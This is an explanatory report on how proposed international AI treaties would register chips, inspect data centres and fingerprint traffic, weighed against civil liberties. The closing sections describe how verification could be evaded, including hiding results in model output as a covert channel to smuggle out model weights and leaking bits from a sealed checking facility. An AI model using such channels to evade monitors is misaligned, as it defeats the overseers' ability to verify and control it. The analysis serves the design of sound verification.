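# AI treaty monitoring and civil liberties: what enforcement would watch, and whether democratic oversight could hold it to account

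## What an AI treaty would have to check, and why that raises questions of freedom

An AI treaty is a proposed agreement between states to limit how far, or how fast, anyone may develop advanced artificial intelligence. No such treaty exists, but several groups of researchers have written detailed plans for one. Most worry that companies racing one another could build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task, before anybody knows how to control it. A government that shares this worry still has a reason to hesitate, because a rival could take the lead by continuing in secret after it stops. The plans therefore rely heavily on verification, which means gathering evidence on whether a party keeps to the treaty. Enforcement is separate and covers what the other parties do to stop or punish a breach, from sanctions to shutting down machines.

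The dispute over civil liberties starts with verification, because someone would have to inspect other people's computers and perhaps what people do with them. Critics say checking on this scale would create a surveillance state. Defenders say the monitoring would mostly cover chips and the buildings that house them, and that people are already watched more closely than that.

### Why the checks fall on hardware

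Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States and China simply volunteered their hardware for inspection, each would assume that the other was hiding some. Each would want proof that does not depend on the other's word.

Software is a poor source of that proof, since anyone can copy a program in minutes and carry it out of the building on a drive. Hardware is easier to find. AI developers use computers for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Training a leading model takes thousands of AI chips, specialised processors unlike those in ordinary phones and laptops. The chips are expensive and use a lot of power, and few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most of them,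 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come from one Dutch company, ASML.

Chips also give treaty drafters a way to measure the size of a training run, by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used in training. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, and by 2025 about thirty models had passed that mark.

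Counting operations becomes a weaker check as researchers find ways to do more with fewer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years. If the trend continued long enough, home computers would become dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers at all, and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable". A treaty that monitors only large machines therefore has to slow this research as well, or finish its work before home computers become dangerous.

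### A halt and a slowdown

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, and their draft of November 2025 is the fuller of the two plans as a legal text. Under this MIRI agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states in halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already exceeded about four times over. Anyone training with more than 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could still use existing models and build narrow systems such as self-driving cars or medical diagnosis tools. Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents (one is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip) would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Scientists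 could not pursue certain lines of AI research. According to MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the draft, an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by unanimity. A technical body beneath it would track chips, review the code and data behind permitted training runs, and pause a run that alarmed it. If a party persisted in building superintelligence, states could move from sanctions and visa bans to cyber or military attack on the facility.

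Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would slow AI development without stopping it. The group, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it as a year-by-year story running to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not listed as a co-author, outlines it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones (98.5% of them, by the group's estimate) and move them into licensed data centres that each side's auditors may inspect. Existing companies continue to train and sell models there, up to a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, they hold the ceiling at about the level of the most capable humans while AI systems work on the safety problem. The plan forbids building any system above the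 ceiling or running AI chips outside the licensed sites. Later, the states also confine AI-assisted economic growth to special zones that every party watches closely, which extends monitoring well beyond computing.

The plans differ over how to handle the steady improvement in training methods. MIRI would restrict the research behind it. Alexander treats it mainly as a deadline. He writes that once a university's hardware can train a dangerous model, two states that distrust each other can no longer make such a deal, and that stopping progress altogether "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions". Plan A would take some easy steps to slow the improvement, but otherwise aims for the agreement to serve its purpose within a decade or two.

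### Three costs to freedom

People who object to monitoring on grounds of liberty may fear quite different losses, and answering one concern may not address the others.

To find undeclared chips, Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, data on power consumption, short-notice inspections, whistleblowers and the work of intelligence agencies. Most of this information would be about companies and buildings, but some would be about individuals. States would check the research limits partly by interviewing scientists with the relevant skills, a group the paper puts at thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide.

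A treaty would also forbid things that people can do now. A university laboratory that trains whatever models it likes on its own cluster might need permission from both a domestic and a foreign inspector. A subject that a researcher has studied for years might become restricted. These would be losses of freedom even if the inspectors never learned anything private about anyone.

Monitoring also gives an authority power that it or its successor could abuse. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change key thresholds in an emergency for up to thirty days without the Executive Council's approval. The body's research division could extend the list of restricted topics. A national government might use a register of chip owners or AI researchers for purposes unrelated to the treaty, which writers on surveillance call function creep. Scher and colleagues concede much of this,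 listing centralised infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers as elements that a government could misuse. They reply that the present course is worse, because whoever first built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps between one and ten people, would hold power with few checks on it. In the same reply they mention multilateral control, narrowly drawn authority and transparency as safeguards for the treaty itself, but do not explain how any of them would operate.

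The distinction matters most when someone proposes a remedy. Engineering can reduce how much inspectors learn, but it doesn't help a scientist whose research topic is forbidden, and it only partly protects against an authority that can also halt a laboratory's machines.

### Activity data and content data

Much of the dispute is about what kind of information inspectors would need. Activity data records what machines are doing, including where a chip is, how much power a building draws and how large a computing job is. Content data is what people write to an AI system and what it answers. Activity data can still reveal something about people, just as an office building's electricity meter shows when staff are at work, but reading a meter is less intrusive than opening their letters.

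Inspectors may be able to check a limit on training largely from activity data. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results almost continuously, whereas chips that answer users' requests work in much smaller groups. An inspector could in principle distinguish the two patterns without reading the content being processed. MIRI's draft would also let the technical body cap the speed at which chips exchange data, which would hamper large training runs whatever the owner intended. Activity data can still be sensitive, especially for companies, because the size and timing of a job may reveal what a firm is building. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

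The two kinds of data are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Under the MIRI agreement, developers seeking approval for a medium-sized training run would have to give inspectors supervised access to their training data, which may include users' conversations. The problem would be harder if someone had already trained a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues designed their controls for training, but they write that a model able to cause catastrophe simply by running, or to automate much of AI development, would call for controls on inference too, and that these "would require more invasive measures". Inference includes answering ordinary people's requests. A treaty could therefore rely largely on activity data if it took effect before anyone trained such a model, but might not be able to afterwards.

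Plan A runs into the same difficulty, since it expects very capable models to be in wide use. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that, to stop such systems escaping human control, AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything they do and refer anything suspicious to human monitors. He is describing systems doing safety research inside guarded data centres. If the same rule covered a system that talked to the public, the monitors could end up reading the public's conversations. Engineers have yet to settle whether network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the traffic on a data centre's cables, could do the checking without exposing what users wrote.

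### The dispute over Plan A

Alexander and the AI Futures Project defend Plan A. Its opponents include Séb Krier of Google DeepMind and the technology writer Ramez Naam. People on both sides have a stake in the plan, since Alexander helped write it and Google DeepMind is one of the companies whose models it would cap.

Some of the criticism is less about surveillance than about who decides. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the plan's requirement that companies be open about how they train models, but calls the plan only half a deal because it details how to make all use of computing visible to governments and gives no procedures for deciding what to do next. Government power without such rules is a concern for liberty even if inspectors never see a private message.

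Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats the United States as though a president could command it. Private firms own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts hear property and constitutional claims. Friedman raises these as obstacles to the plan, but they are also the most obvious protection against abuse. China has no close equivalent, and Friedman argues that AI could further concentrate power in its Party-state.

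### The diplomatic position in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, the two governments most likely to lead such a treaty were talking about AI, but public accounts of their talks mentioned no negotiations over limiting AI training or inspecting data centres.

The current round of contacts began in September, when Chinese and US teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observe in *Before the first AI crisis* that President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week ended without a formal AI agreement. It did produce a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American statement gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026" and the Chinese statement as "in November 2026", according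 to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both. President Trump set limits at once, telling reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that, with America ahead, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Both the MIRI agreement and Plan A would require the United States to open up, since each depends on letting the other side's inspectors in.

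Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would contain or when they would be negotiated, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. None of the written statements from the talks include that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained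 how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither KJZZ's report nor VOA's mentions a separate session of the dialogue announced in September, so it is unclear whether one took place or the presidents' conversation replaced it.

MIRI expected states to need preliminary steps before signing its draft. Its summary describes a possible sequence that starts with a joint pledge against AI attacks on critical infrastructure, moves to secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and only then reaches limits that inspectors could verify. The incident channel would fit early in that sequence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable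 future". MIRI and the AI Futures Project both acknowledge that it may take a crisis to change that, and in a crisis legislators would have little time to examine the powers they were granting.

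## Registering AI chips and inspecting data centres

Both plans start with a list of where the world's AI chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, including the MIRI agreement but not Plan A. Seven include a register of chip locations, and seven include on-site inspectors. Of the eight, only the MIRI agreement would make owners move their chips into monitored buildings, and only two would require companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are.

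How much a register reveals about people depends on details such as who fills in the form and what happens when somebody sells a used chip.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

Under the MIRI agreement, monitoring starts before a chip is complete. Scher and colleagues propose that the technical body coordinate checks at the plants that make the processors and at those that make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processors, and then follow the parts through testing, packaging and assembly. A plant that the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Under Plan A, as Scott Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, factories would register with the government and accept inspections. The records at this stage would cover the output of a few companies, and few people outside those companies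 would have any reason to appear in them.

When chips are sold, Plan A would require the buyer (Google, in Alexander's example) to register too and to accept inspections. In the MIRI draft, the technical body tracks sales, with a presumption of approval when both sides are in member states and a presumption of refusal when the buyer is outside them. Scher and colleagues see some risk that somebody will build a large cluster from loose chips, so governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent. This is the first stage at which a private person could enter the record, for example by buying two H100s for a home workshop. Scher and colleagues decided against formally registering every such chip, partly because they expect few to be unaccounted for once owners have declared the larger clusters.

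Authorities would trace chips already in use through several years of sales records from manufacturers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server companies such as Dell. It is easier to identify a chip's owner from such records than its location. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. Epoch identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, but matched only 15% to a particular site. It looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so inspectors with legal powers would probably do better.

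Under Plan A, owners would need permission to resell chips. MIRI's draft covers any transfer, including one between two sites in the same country. The government must give the technical body 14 days' notice, wait for its approval, and let inspectors watch the transfer.

Once the treaty takes effect, each government has 120 days to submit a register of the larger clusters in its territory, and must update it at least every 90 days. The register must list the location, type and number of the chips, any serial numbers, and how the chips are connected to one another. It does not have to name the people who use the machines.

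Inspection would subject more people to monitoring, chiefly staff. The parties could keep inspectors permanently at sites with registered clusters, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power, heat and network activity. Operators would declare what jobs they ran, and the technical body could have some of them rerun as a check. At military and intelligence sites, automated checks could replace some access by foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues point to American precedents for keeping inspectors constantly on site: the nuclear regulator has two at every commercial nuclear power plant, and meat producers may not slaughter animals without inspectors present. Plan A's data centres would have to prove that they were very secure against cyber-attack, and any that trained models would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database.

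Inspections of suspected secret sites could reach individuals more directly. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, carries a parallel text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft would give a government 24 hours to open a suspected site once the treaty's agency called for an inspection. In the meantime, officials of the agency or of another member state could inspect any person or vehicle leaving. A foreign official might therefore search the bag of an engineer going home, and courts would have to decide whether domestic law required a warrant first. A majority of the agency's executive council would have to approve each inspection, and no country would face more than twenty a year unless the council raised the limit.

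The MIRI agreement treats a broken chip as working until the technical body has arranged for somebody to certify its destruction. Nobody could salvage or resell the parts without permission. This rule would mostly affect repair businesses. Scher and colleagues also want investigators to watch these businesses, because chips that a company has written off can end up on the black market. They suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price.

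### What the thresholds permit

Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be registered. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second (faster than home internet), or if their owner networks them to work on the same job. Two servers with eight H100s each therefore fall outside the rule, but adding a third in the same building brings in all 24 chips. The definition doesn't depend on who owns the chips, so two university departments could form a registrable cluster without knowing about each other's chips. The book behind the parallel draft had suggested a limit half as high.

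Separate limits on training apply whatever the size of the machine. The MIRI draft caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval above 10²², and prohibits post-training above 10²³. Post-training is further training of a model after its initial training, and the draft's definition includes any training of a model that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have openly released many such models, and no treaty could recall them, but a limit on post-training would stop people from making large improvements to them.

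Under the MIRI agreement, anyone planning a run above 10²² would report it beforehand and submit the code. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The parallel draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same thresholds but is gentler on developers. Thirty days without an answer would count as approval unless the agency asked for more time, and the agency would keep what it learned confidential unless it found a violation. The MIRI agreement's technical body, by contrast, would pass information about declared runs to Washington and Beijing. Both documents describe their numbers as guesses.

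The thresholds are easier to judge as working time. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at half precision, a common number format in AI work. If training software achieves 40% of that speed, the largest cluster that nobody has to register would do this much in a day:

16 chips × 10¹⁵ operations × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

It would reach 10²² operations in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years for the same machines because they assume 50% efficiency and a less precise number format that the chip processes about twice as fast. The draft counts operations by whichever method gives the higher total, so a developer would gain no extra allowance by switching format. In each table cell, the first figure uses the slower assumptions and the second uses those of Scher and colleagues.

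| Hardware | 10²² FLOP: approval needed above this | 10²³ FLOP: post-training banned above this | 10²⁴ FLOP: training banned above this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 or 7 days | 181 or 73 days | 5 or 2 years |
| 24 H100s | 12 or 5 days | 121 or 49 days | 3.3 or 1.3 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 7 or 3 hours | 2.9 or 1.2 days | 29 or 12 days |

Scher and colleagues accept that people could exceed the lowest threshold with undeclared chips, and rely on the highest taking too long to reach to be practical. The middle threshold is a bigger problem for them, because somebody with 16 H100s and no duty to register could complete a forbidden post-training run in two and a half to six months. To catch it, a government would need a tip-off or some form of monitoring that covers smaller owners.

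### A gaming computer, a laboratory and a cloud company

A gaming computer is far too small to require registration. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, even a full H100 would have to run continuously for about 117 days to reach the 10²² FLOP threshold. A gaming card is slower, so nobody would reach it by accident.

Although the arithmetic is reassuring, the draft's wording could cover consumer devices. Its definition of an AI chip includes GPUs, the graphics processors found in gaming computers, and NPUs, small AI processors found in many recent phones and laptops. The clauses on tracking sales and giving notice of transfers apply to "AI chips" and set no minimum size. On a literal reading, a student selling a used graphics card would have to give two weeks' notice and get an international body's consent. Scher and colleagues clearly do not intend this. They write that inspectors could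 recognise AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory, and that monitoring the factories would have little effect on products such as smartphone chips. But whether a gaming computer is exempt depends on the exact definition, which they leave to an annex that nobody has written.

Under the treaty, a university with a laboratory cluster of 24 H100s would have to declare it. The university would probably also have to move the cluster out of the building, since Scher and colleagues propose putting clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents in monitored facilities. The university would still own the chips, and its scientists would use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think this is "not overly onerous", because many people already rent computing that way. But a group that chose to own its machines would now depend on somebody else to keep them running. The laboratory could not avoid the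 rule by moving one server across the street, because the draft forbids splitting a cluster for that purpose.

Small experiments would still need no approval. A run that kept all 24 chips busy for more than five to twelve days would need both inspectors' signatures, and the inspectors would get supervised access to the training data, which at a medical laboratory could include patients' records. Scher and colleagues list health information among the things that access logs and a ban on copying should protect.

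It isn't clear how soon any of this would happen, because the treaty text gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, while an appendix allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A laboratory that hadn't heard of the rule might be in breach of it for most of that time.

A large cloud company would face every duty described so far, though its biggest data centres could stay in place and in private hands, with inspectors inside. The register would not list its customers, but some would become visible by reporting their training runs. A start-up that rented 1,000 H100s for a day to train a model would have to report the run in advance, because those chips pass 10²² FLOP within three to seven hours. It would not have to report using the same chips to run an existing model.

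### The comparison with controlled medicines

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that none of this is unusual. He compares it to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, pharmacies must prove they are secure, and each sale to a patient goes into a database that any doctor in the state can consult. He finds these rules annoying and blames them for extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. But they have not turned the country into a dystopia, and he expects chip factories would be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies.

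Alexander's comparison works well for the register and even understates his case, because the medicines database records what individual patients take and a chip register would contain nothing as intimate. He seems to overlook those patients, who by his own account are in a database, when he writes that "most people who weren't Xanax factories weren't affected in any way."

The comparison with drug regulation works less well for what happens inside the data centre. Drug regulators count pills and check locks, but a chip can do almost any computation, so a treaty inspector has to find out what it is doing. That takes continuous measurement and sometimes a rerun of the work. The inspector may also represent a rival state. Plan A would eventually let either Washington or Beijing halt the chips remotely, a power that no foreign government has over an American pharmacy.

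Alexander separates the direct effects of a rule from the harm done in enforcing it. His example of enforcement harm is the ban on cocaine, which led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and drug cartels. Yet American law controls cocaine and Xanax under the same statute, the Controlled Substances Act. Police enforce it differently for the two drugs, in large part because of the size of the illegal trade. AI chips are already traded illegally, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Their methods for finding hidden chips include sting operations in which officials pose as buyers or sellers. But Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret factory could not produce leading AI chips today, so a black market can only divert chips that a known company has made. That should keep it smaller and easier to police than the drug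 trade.

Alexander also estimates the burden on the chip industry. He suggests that Plan A would move it from about the 50th percentile to the 95th among American industries for how annoying it is to work in, and would raise chip prices by perhaps "a few percent". A footnote gives three separate estimates of the percentile change: 40th to 75th from Alexander himself, 20th to 95th from a chip expert he consulted, and 60th to 97th from Claude Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic.

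These estimates are all guesses, and Astral Codex Ten offers no ranking of industries to support them. They disagree about today's position almost as much as about the future one, but they agree on the direction, and two of the three put the result near the top of the scale. A place near the top seems about right for the MIRI agreement too, given that its drafters look to nuclear power stations for precedent. But the percentiles measure how annoying regulation is for companies. A rule can be burdensome or light whether or not it exposes people's private lives, so the percentiles are little guide to surveillance.

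### How household devices could come in

Alexander tells people worried about their laptops that the rules concern chips costing about $40,000 each. Linking many cheap chips together is a poor substitute, because they exchange data slowly and have too little memory. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest training run so far to be spread across separate locations reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that one used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which is more than any government could assemble in secret.

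The AI Futures Project still treats consumer hardware as a risk, because an AI-driven boom could multiply the number of devices. Plan A includes two possible responses if production seems likely to reach about twice today's level. One is cap-and-trade, in which governments limit total supply and let companies trade permits, raising device prices. The other is to redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, after which people could buy as many as they liked. At current growth rates, production would reach about twice today's level in the mid-2030s.

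Neither response would require anyone to look inside a home. Alexander describes the first as a tax and says that buyers would not need a licence. The second would restrict freedom more than his summary suggests. A student who trains small models on a laptop today might in future own a computer that blocked such training, with no official to ask for an exception.

Better algorithms could bring household devices under registration sooner than a boom in production would. If training efficiency keeps improving threefold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a regulator would have to lower the limit on unregistered clusters just as fast to maintain the same protection. The limit would fall from sixteen H100s to about five after one year, less than two after two years, and about 0.6 after three, which a household with a couple of good gaming cards could reach. Over the same three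 years, Plan A's 5% to 10% of the world's devices would shrink to between 0.2% and 0.4%, if the estimate refers to a model at today's frontier.

These figures assume that neither treaty slows the research. The rate is also an average of past progress, and more efficient algorithms would not make phones any better at exchanging data. Still, Scher and colleagues write that the limit might have to drop to eight H100-equivalents. The technical body could lower it quickly in an emergency, a power that is open to abuse.

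According to Koopmanschap and Barten, registers and factory checks would still work fairly well under lower limits, because inspectors can follow each new chip from the factory, however small the cluster it ends up in. Searches for hidden chips would fail first. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, largely from their cooling equipment. The further a site falls below that size, the more it looks like any other building, and there are many more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards to further research.

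The treaty could affect the devices of people in non-member countries much earlier. The MIRI agreement would require permission and tracking for exports of any advanced chip to non-members, including chips not meant for AI. It defines "advanced" as anything made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Most modern phones and laptops contain such chips. The draft does not settle whether exporting a finished phone counts as transferring the chip inside it.

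## Monitoring data-centre traffic, and who could read it

Even a perfect register of chips would not show what the chips were doing. Power use and traffic patterns give an inspector some idea, but an operator could try to disguise training as inference. The two also look increasingly alike from outside, because developers now do much of their training by having a model produce answers, as it would for customers, and adjusting it towards the ones that succeed.

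In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a way to check how AI compute is used. He works at MIRI, which wants an AI treaty, and he presents the paper as a draft open to correction. He thinks inspectors would learn too little from totals, such as the FLOPs used in training or the share of capacity spent on it. Totals cannot show whether someone has broken other rules that states might agree to, such as a requirement that companies run only approved models or a ban on using AI for fraud or covert propaganda. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every computation a model performs. A cap on training alone would not strictly require that much detail, and he asks readers whether he is attempting too much.

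### From the tap to the verdict

The design would record all the data centre's traffic but examine very little of it. The two parties are the data centre's operator and an inspector working for a rival state.

When a tenant asks a chatbot to help her write to her landlord, her request crosses the internet encrypted, and the data centre decrypts it on arrival. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a network tap just behind the point of decryption, so her words would pass through the device in readable form. If the operator also encrypted traffic on its internal cables, it would have to store the keys so that the traffic could be decrypted for a later check.

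The tap would group the passing data, including the tenant's letter, and send the inspector only a hash of each group, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single comma in the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the text. Sending the hash makes a cryptographic commitment, which exposes any later change to the record without revealing anything readable. Somebody who guessed a group's exact contents could confirm the guess by hashing it, but guessing correctly would be hard in practice because the letter travels in the same stream as other customers' traffic, file transfers and engineers' maintenance work.

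The operator might fear that the inspector's tap was smuggling text out along with the hashes. So the operator splits the outgoing fibre, takes its own copy of the signal, recalculates every hash and compares. The splitter can be just strands of glass fused together, with no electronics to sabotage, and both sides can examine it under a microscope. The operator also converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in its timing or colour.

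Only the operator keeps the readable data, along with an index of which hashes belong to which job. Later, perhaps much later, the inspector picks a sample of hashes and demands the data behind them. The operator sends this data to a sealed facility inside the same data centre. The facility might be as small as three racks of servers, and its only connections to outside networks are a few tightly controlled links. It contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each set checks that the data match the hashes, reruns the model on the tenant's request to see whether it gives the same answer, and applies whatever test the treaty prescribes.

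An answer leaves the facility only if the computers agree on it. If they find nothing wrong, the inspector gets little more than the hashes it asked about. If they find a violation, they can identify the suspicious data by its hash without disclosing the text.

A check fails if data are missing or don't match their hash. If a rerun gives a different answer, or the computers disagree, an investigation follows. Cankaya leaves open what happens in an investigation, treating it as partly a political question. The answer matters a good deal to users, because officials would have the strongest reason to ask for the text itself during an investigation.

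Engineers set a precedent in arms control by building instruments that measure the radiation from a nuclear warhead inside a sealed system and show inspectors only whether the warhead passes. Those instruments perform one fixed calculation, but the facility in Cankaya's design would have to run large AI models and whatever screening programs the parties later chose, which would give an attacker far more to exploit. He writes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and managed it only for extremely simple chips. He therefore relies on computers that check one another.

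### Who would hold the tenant's letter

| Party | What it would hold | Could it read the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operator | All recorded traffic, in readable form | Yes |
| Operator's own government | Nothing directly | Yes, if it can make the operator hand over records |
| Rival state's inspector | Hashes, any labels the operator provides, and verdicts | Not unless the tap or the sealed facility leaks |
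| Sealed facility | The sampled data and a copy of the model | Its computers could, but no person should |

The design does little to protect users from the operator's own government. Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which each government and all its companies act as one party and try to deceive the other side. Under that assumption, there is no point in protecting a company's customers from their own state. The splitters and sealed computers would help protect American users from the Chinese government and Chinese users from the US government, but users' protection from their own government would depend on their country's laws.

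The operator would also have to keep records that it might otherwise delete. Under zero data retention, an AI provider does not store users' requests or the model's answers. An operator that had deleted the tenant's letter could not produce it for the inspector and would fail the check. It could perhaps regenerate the model's answer by running the model again, but it could not regenerate what the user typed. So a provider cannot promise to delete a conversation immediately if a treaty requires that conversation to be available for audit.

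A treaty could reduce the conflict by drawing each sample within hours and letting the operator delete everything else. Cankaya prefers to keep old records available, because inspectors could re-examine them with better software and a cheat would have to anticipate tests not yet invented. Keeping them would also expose a user's old conversations to tests that did not exist when she wrote them. Cost would do little to limit how long operators kept the records, as Cankaya and Kryś's team estimate that storage is a negligible share of a modern data centre's cost.

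Network taps are already widely used. The German stock exchange uses them to record trading traffic, and telephone and internet companies use them for wiretaps. Cankaya notes that about 100 American service providers have installed one firm's probe to comply with the law on lawful interception. The hardware that fingerprints traffic is closely related to the hardware that copies it. Cankaya wants the tap's function fixed in its circuits so that nobody can reprogram it, which would protect against a hacker or a dishonest inspector. It would not stop a government from ordering a second tap on the same cable to copy everything. A government with the legal power to order this could do so today, with or without a treaty.

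### What three hundred checks can show

If a share *f* of the recorded jobs breaks the rules, a check on one randomly chosen job finds nothing wrong with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* checks find at least one violation is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of jobs violate the treaty and an inspector checks 300 at random, the chance of finding no violations is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the inspector catches the operator about 95% of the time. The total number of jobs does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks work about as well for ten billion jobs as for a million. Opinion polls rely on the same fact when they use a thousand people to represent a large country.

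Smaller violations take more checks to detect. If only 0.1% of jobs break the rules, 300 checks catch the operator about 26% of the time, and getting back to 95% takes 3,000. An inspector who ran 300 checks a day would reach that number in ten days. Cankaya argues that being caught even once would be too damaging for a state with a reputation to lose, so it will not cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the damage from being caught, exceeds what it hopes to gain.

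The low number of checks is good for privacy. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 processors answering about 17 billion requests a day. If our tenant sends 20 requests a day and the inspector checks 300 a day, the chance that any of her requests enters the sealed facility in a year is about one in 7,800.

Whether 300 checks a day are enough depends on what the treaty forbids. If they find nothing, up to 1% of requests could still have broken the rules, which in this example is 170 million requests. That may be tolerable under a treaty that limits training, because a useful training run takes an enormous amount of computing and is hard to fit into a small share of the jobs. The same number of checks would be useless against requests for help with a biological weapon, where a few could be too many. To be 95% sure that fewer than one request in a million broke the rules, the inspector would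 need about three million checks a day, and 17,000 forbidden requests a day could still go unnoticed. At that rate, the tenant could expect one of her requests to go through the facility about once a year. Enforcing a stricter rule on what people may use AI for would therefore mean sending far more of their conversations through the facility.

If an operator could log a forbidden training run as a single job among a million, a sample of 300 jobs would almost certainly miss it. Cankaya wants inspectors to sample smaller units of work, such as one pass of data through the model, so that a large run produces many log entries.

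### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only jobs that the tap recorded. An operator who ran a forbidden job and got the results out by another route could escape detection however many checks inspectors ran. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the building as well as the cables, with guards, cameras and sensors for stray radio signals. They could also have a machine fill its memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden job, and then test whether it held all the data.

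An operator might even send results out through the tap, hidden in a model's output. AI models usually choose their words partly at random, and slight differences in how chips round numbers mean that a rerun may not match the original exactly. An operator could use those differences to encode messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that they could carry about 0.1 bits per token, a token being a word or part of one. If 200,000 processors each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the total would be 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a large model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the operator controls every output and the processors run constantly. Software that gives exactly the same result each time would solve the problem. Some developers already have such software, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that its version is only slightly slower.

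If the test recognises only half of the violations it examines, the 95% chance of detection in the example falls to 78%. If it wrongly flags one innocent job in a thousand, a daily audit of 300 jobs would raise about 110 false alarms a year. Cankaya proposes resolving these through steps of increasing disclosure that the parties agree on in advance. A false alarm could therefore expose an innocent user's conversation to people who would otherwise not see it.

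Leaks from the sealed facility to the inspector would be the most serious failure, because the facility's computers would handle both customers' data and the model. Cankaya writes that even a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter. A dishonest computer could send one bit by pretending to disagree with the others, since the inspector would notice that no answer came out. He proposes limiting how many such faults each side may have before the other becomes suspicious.

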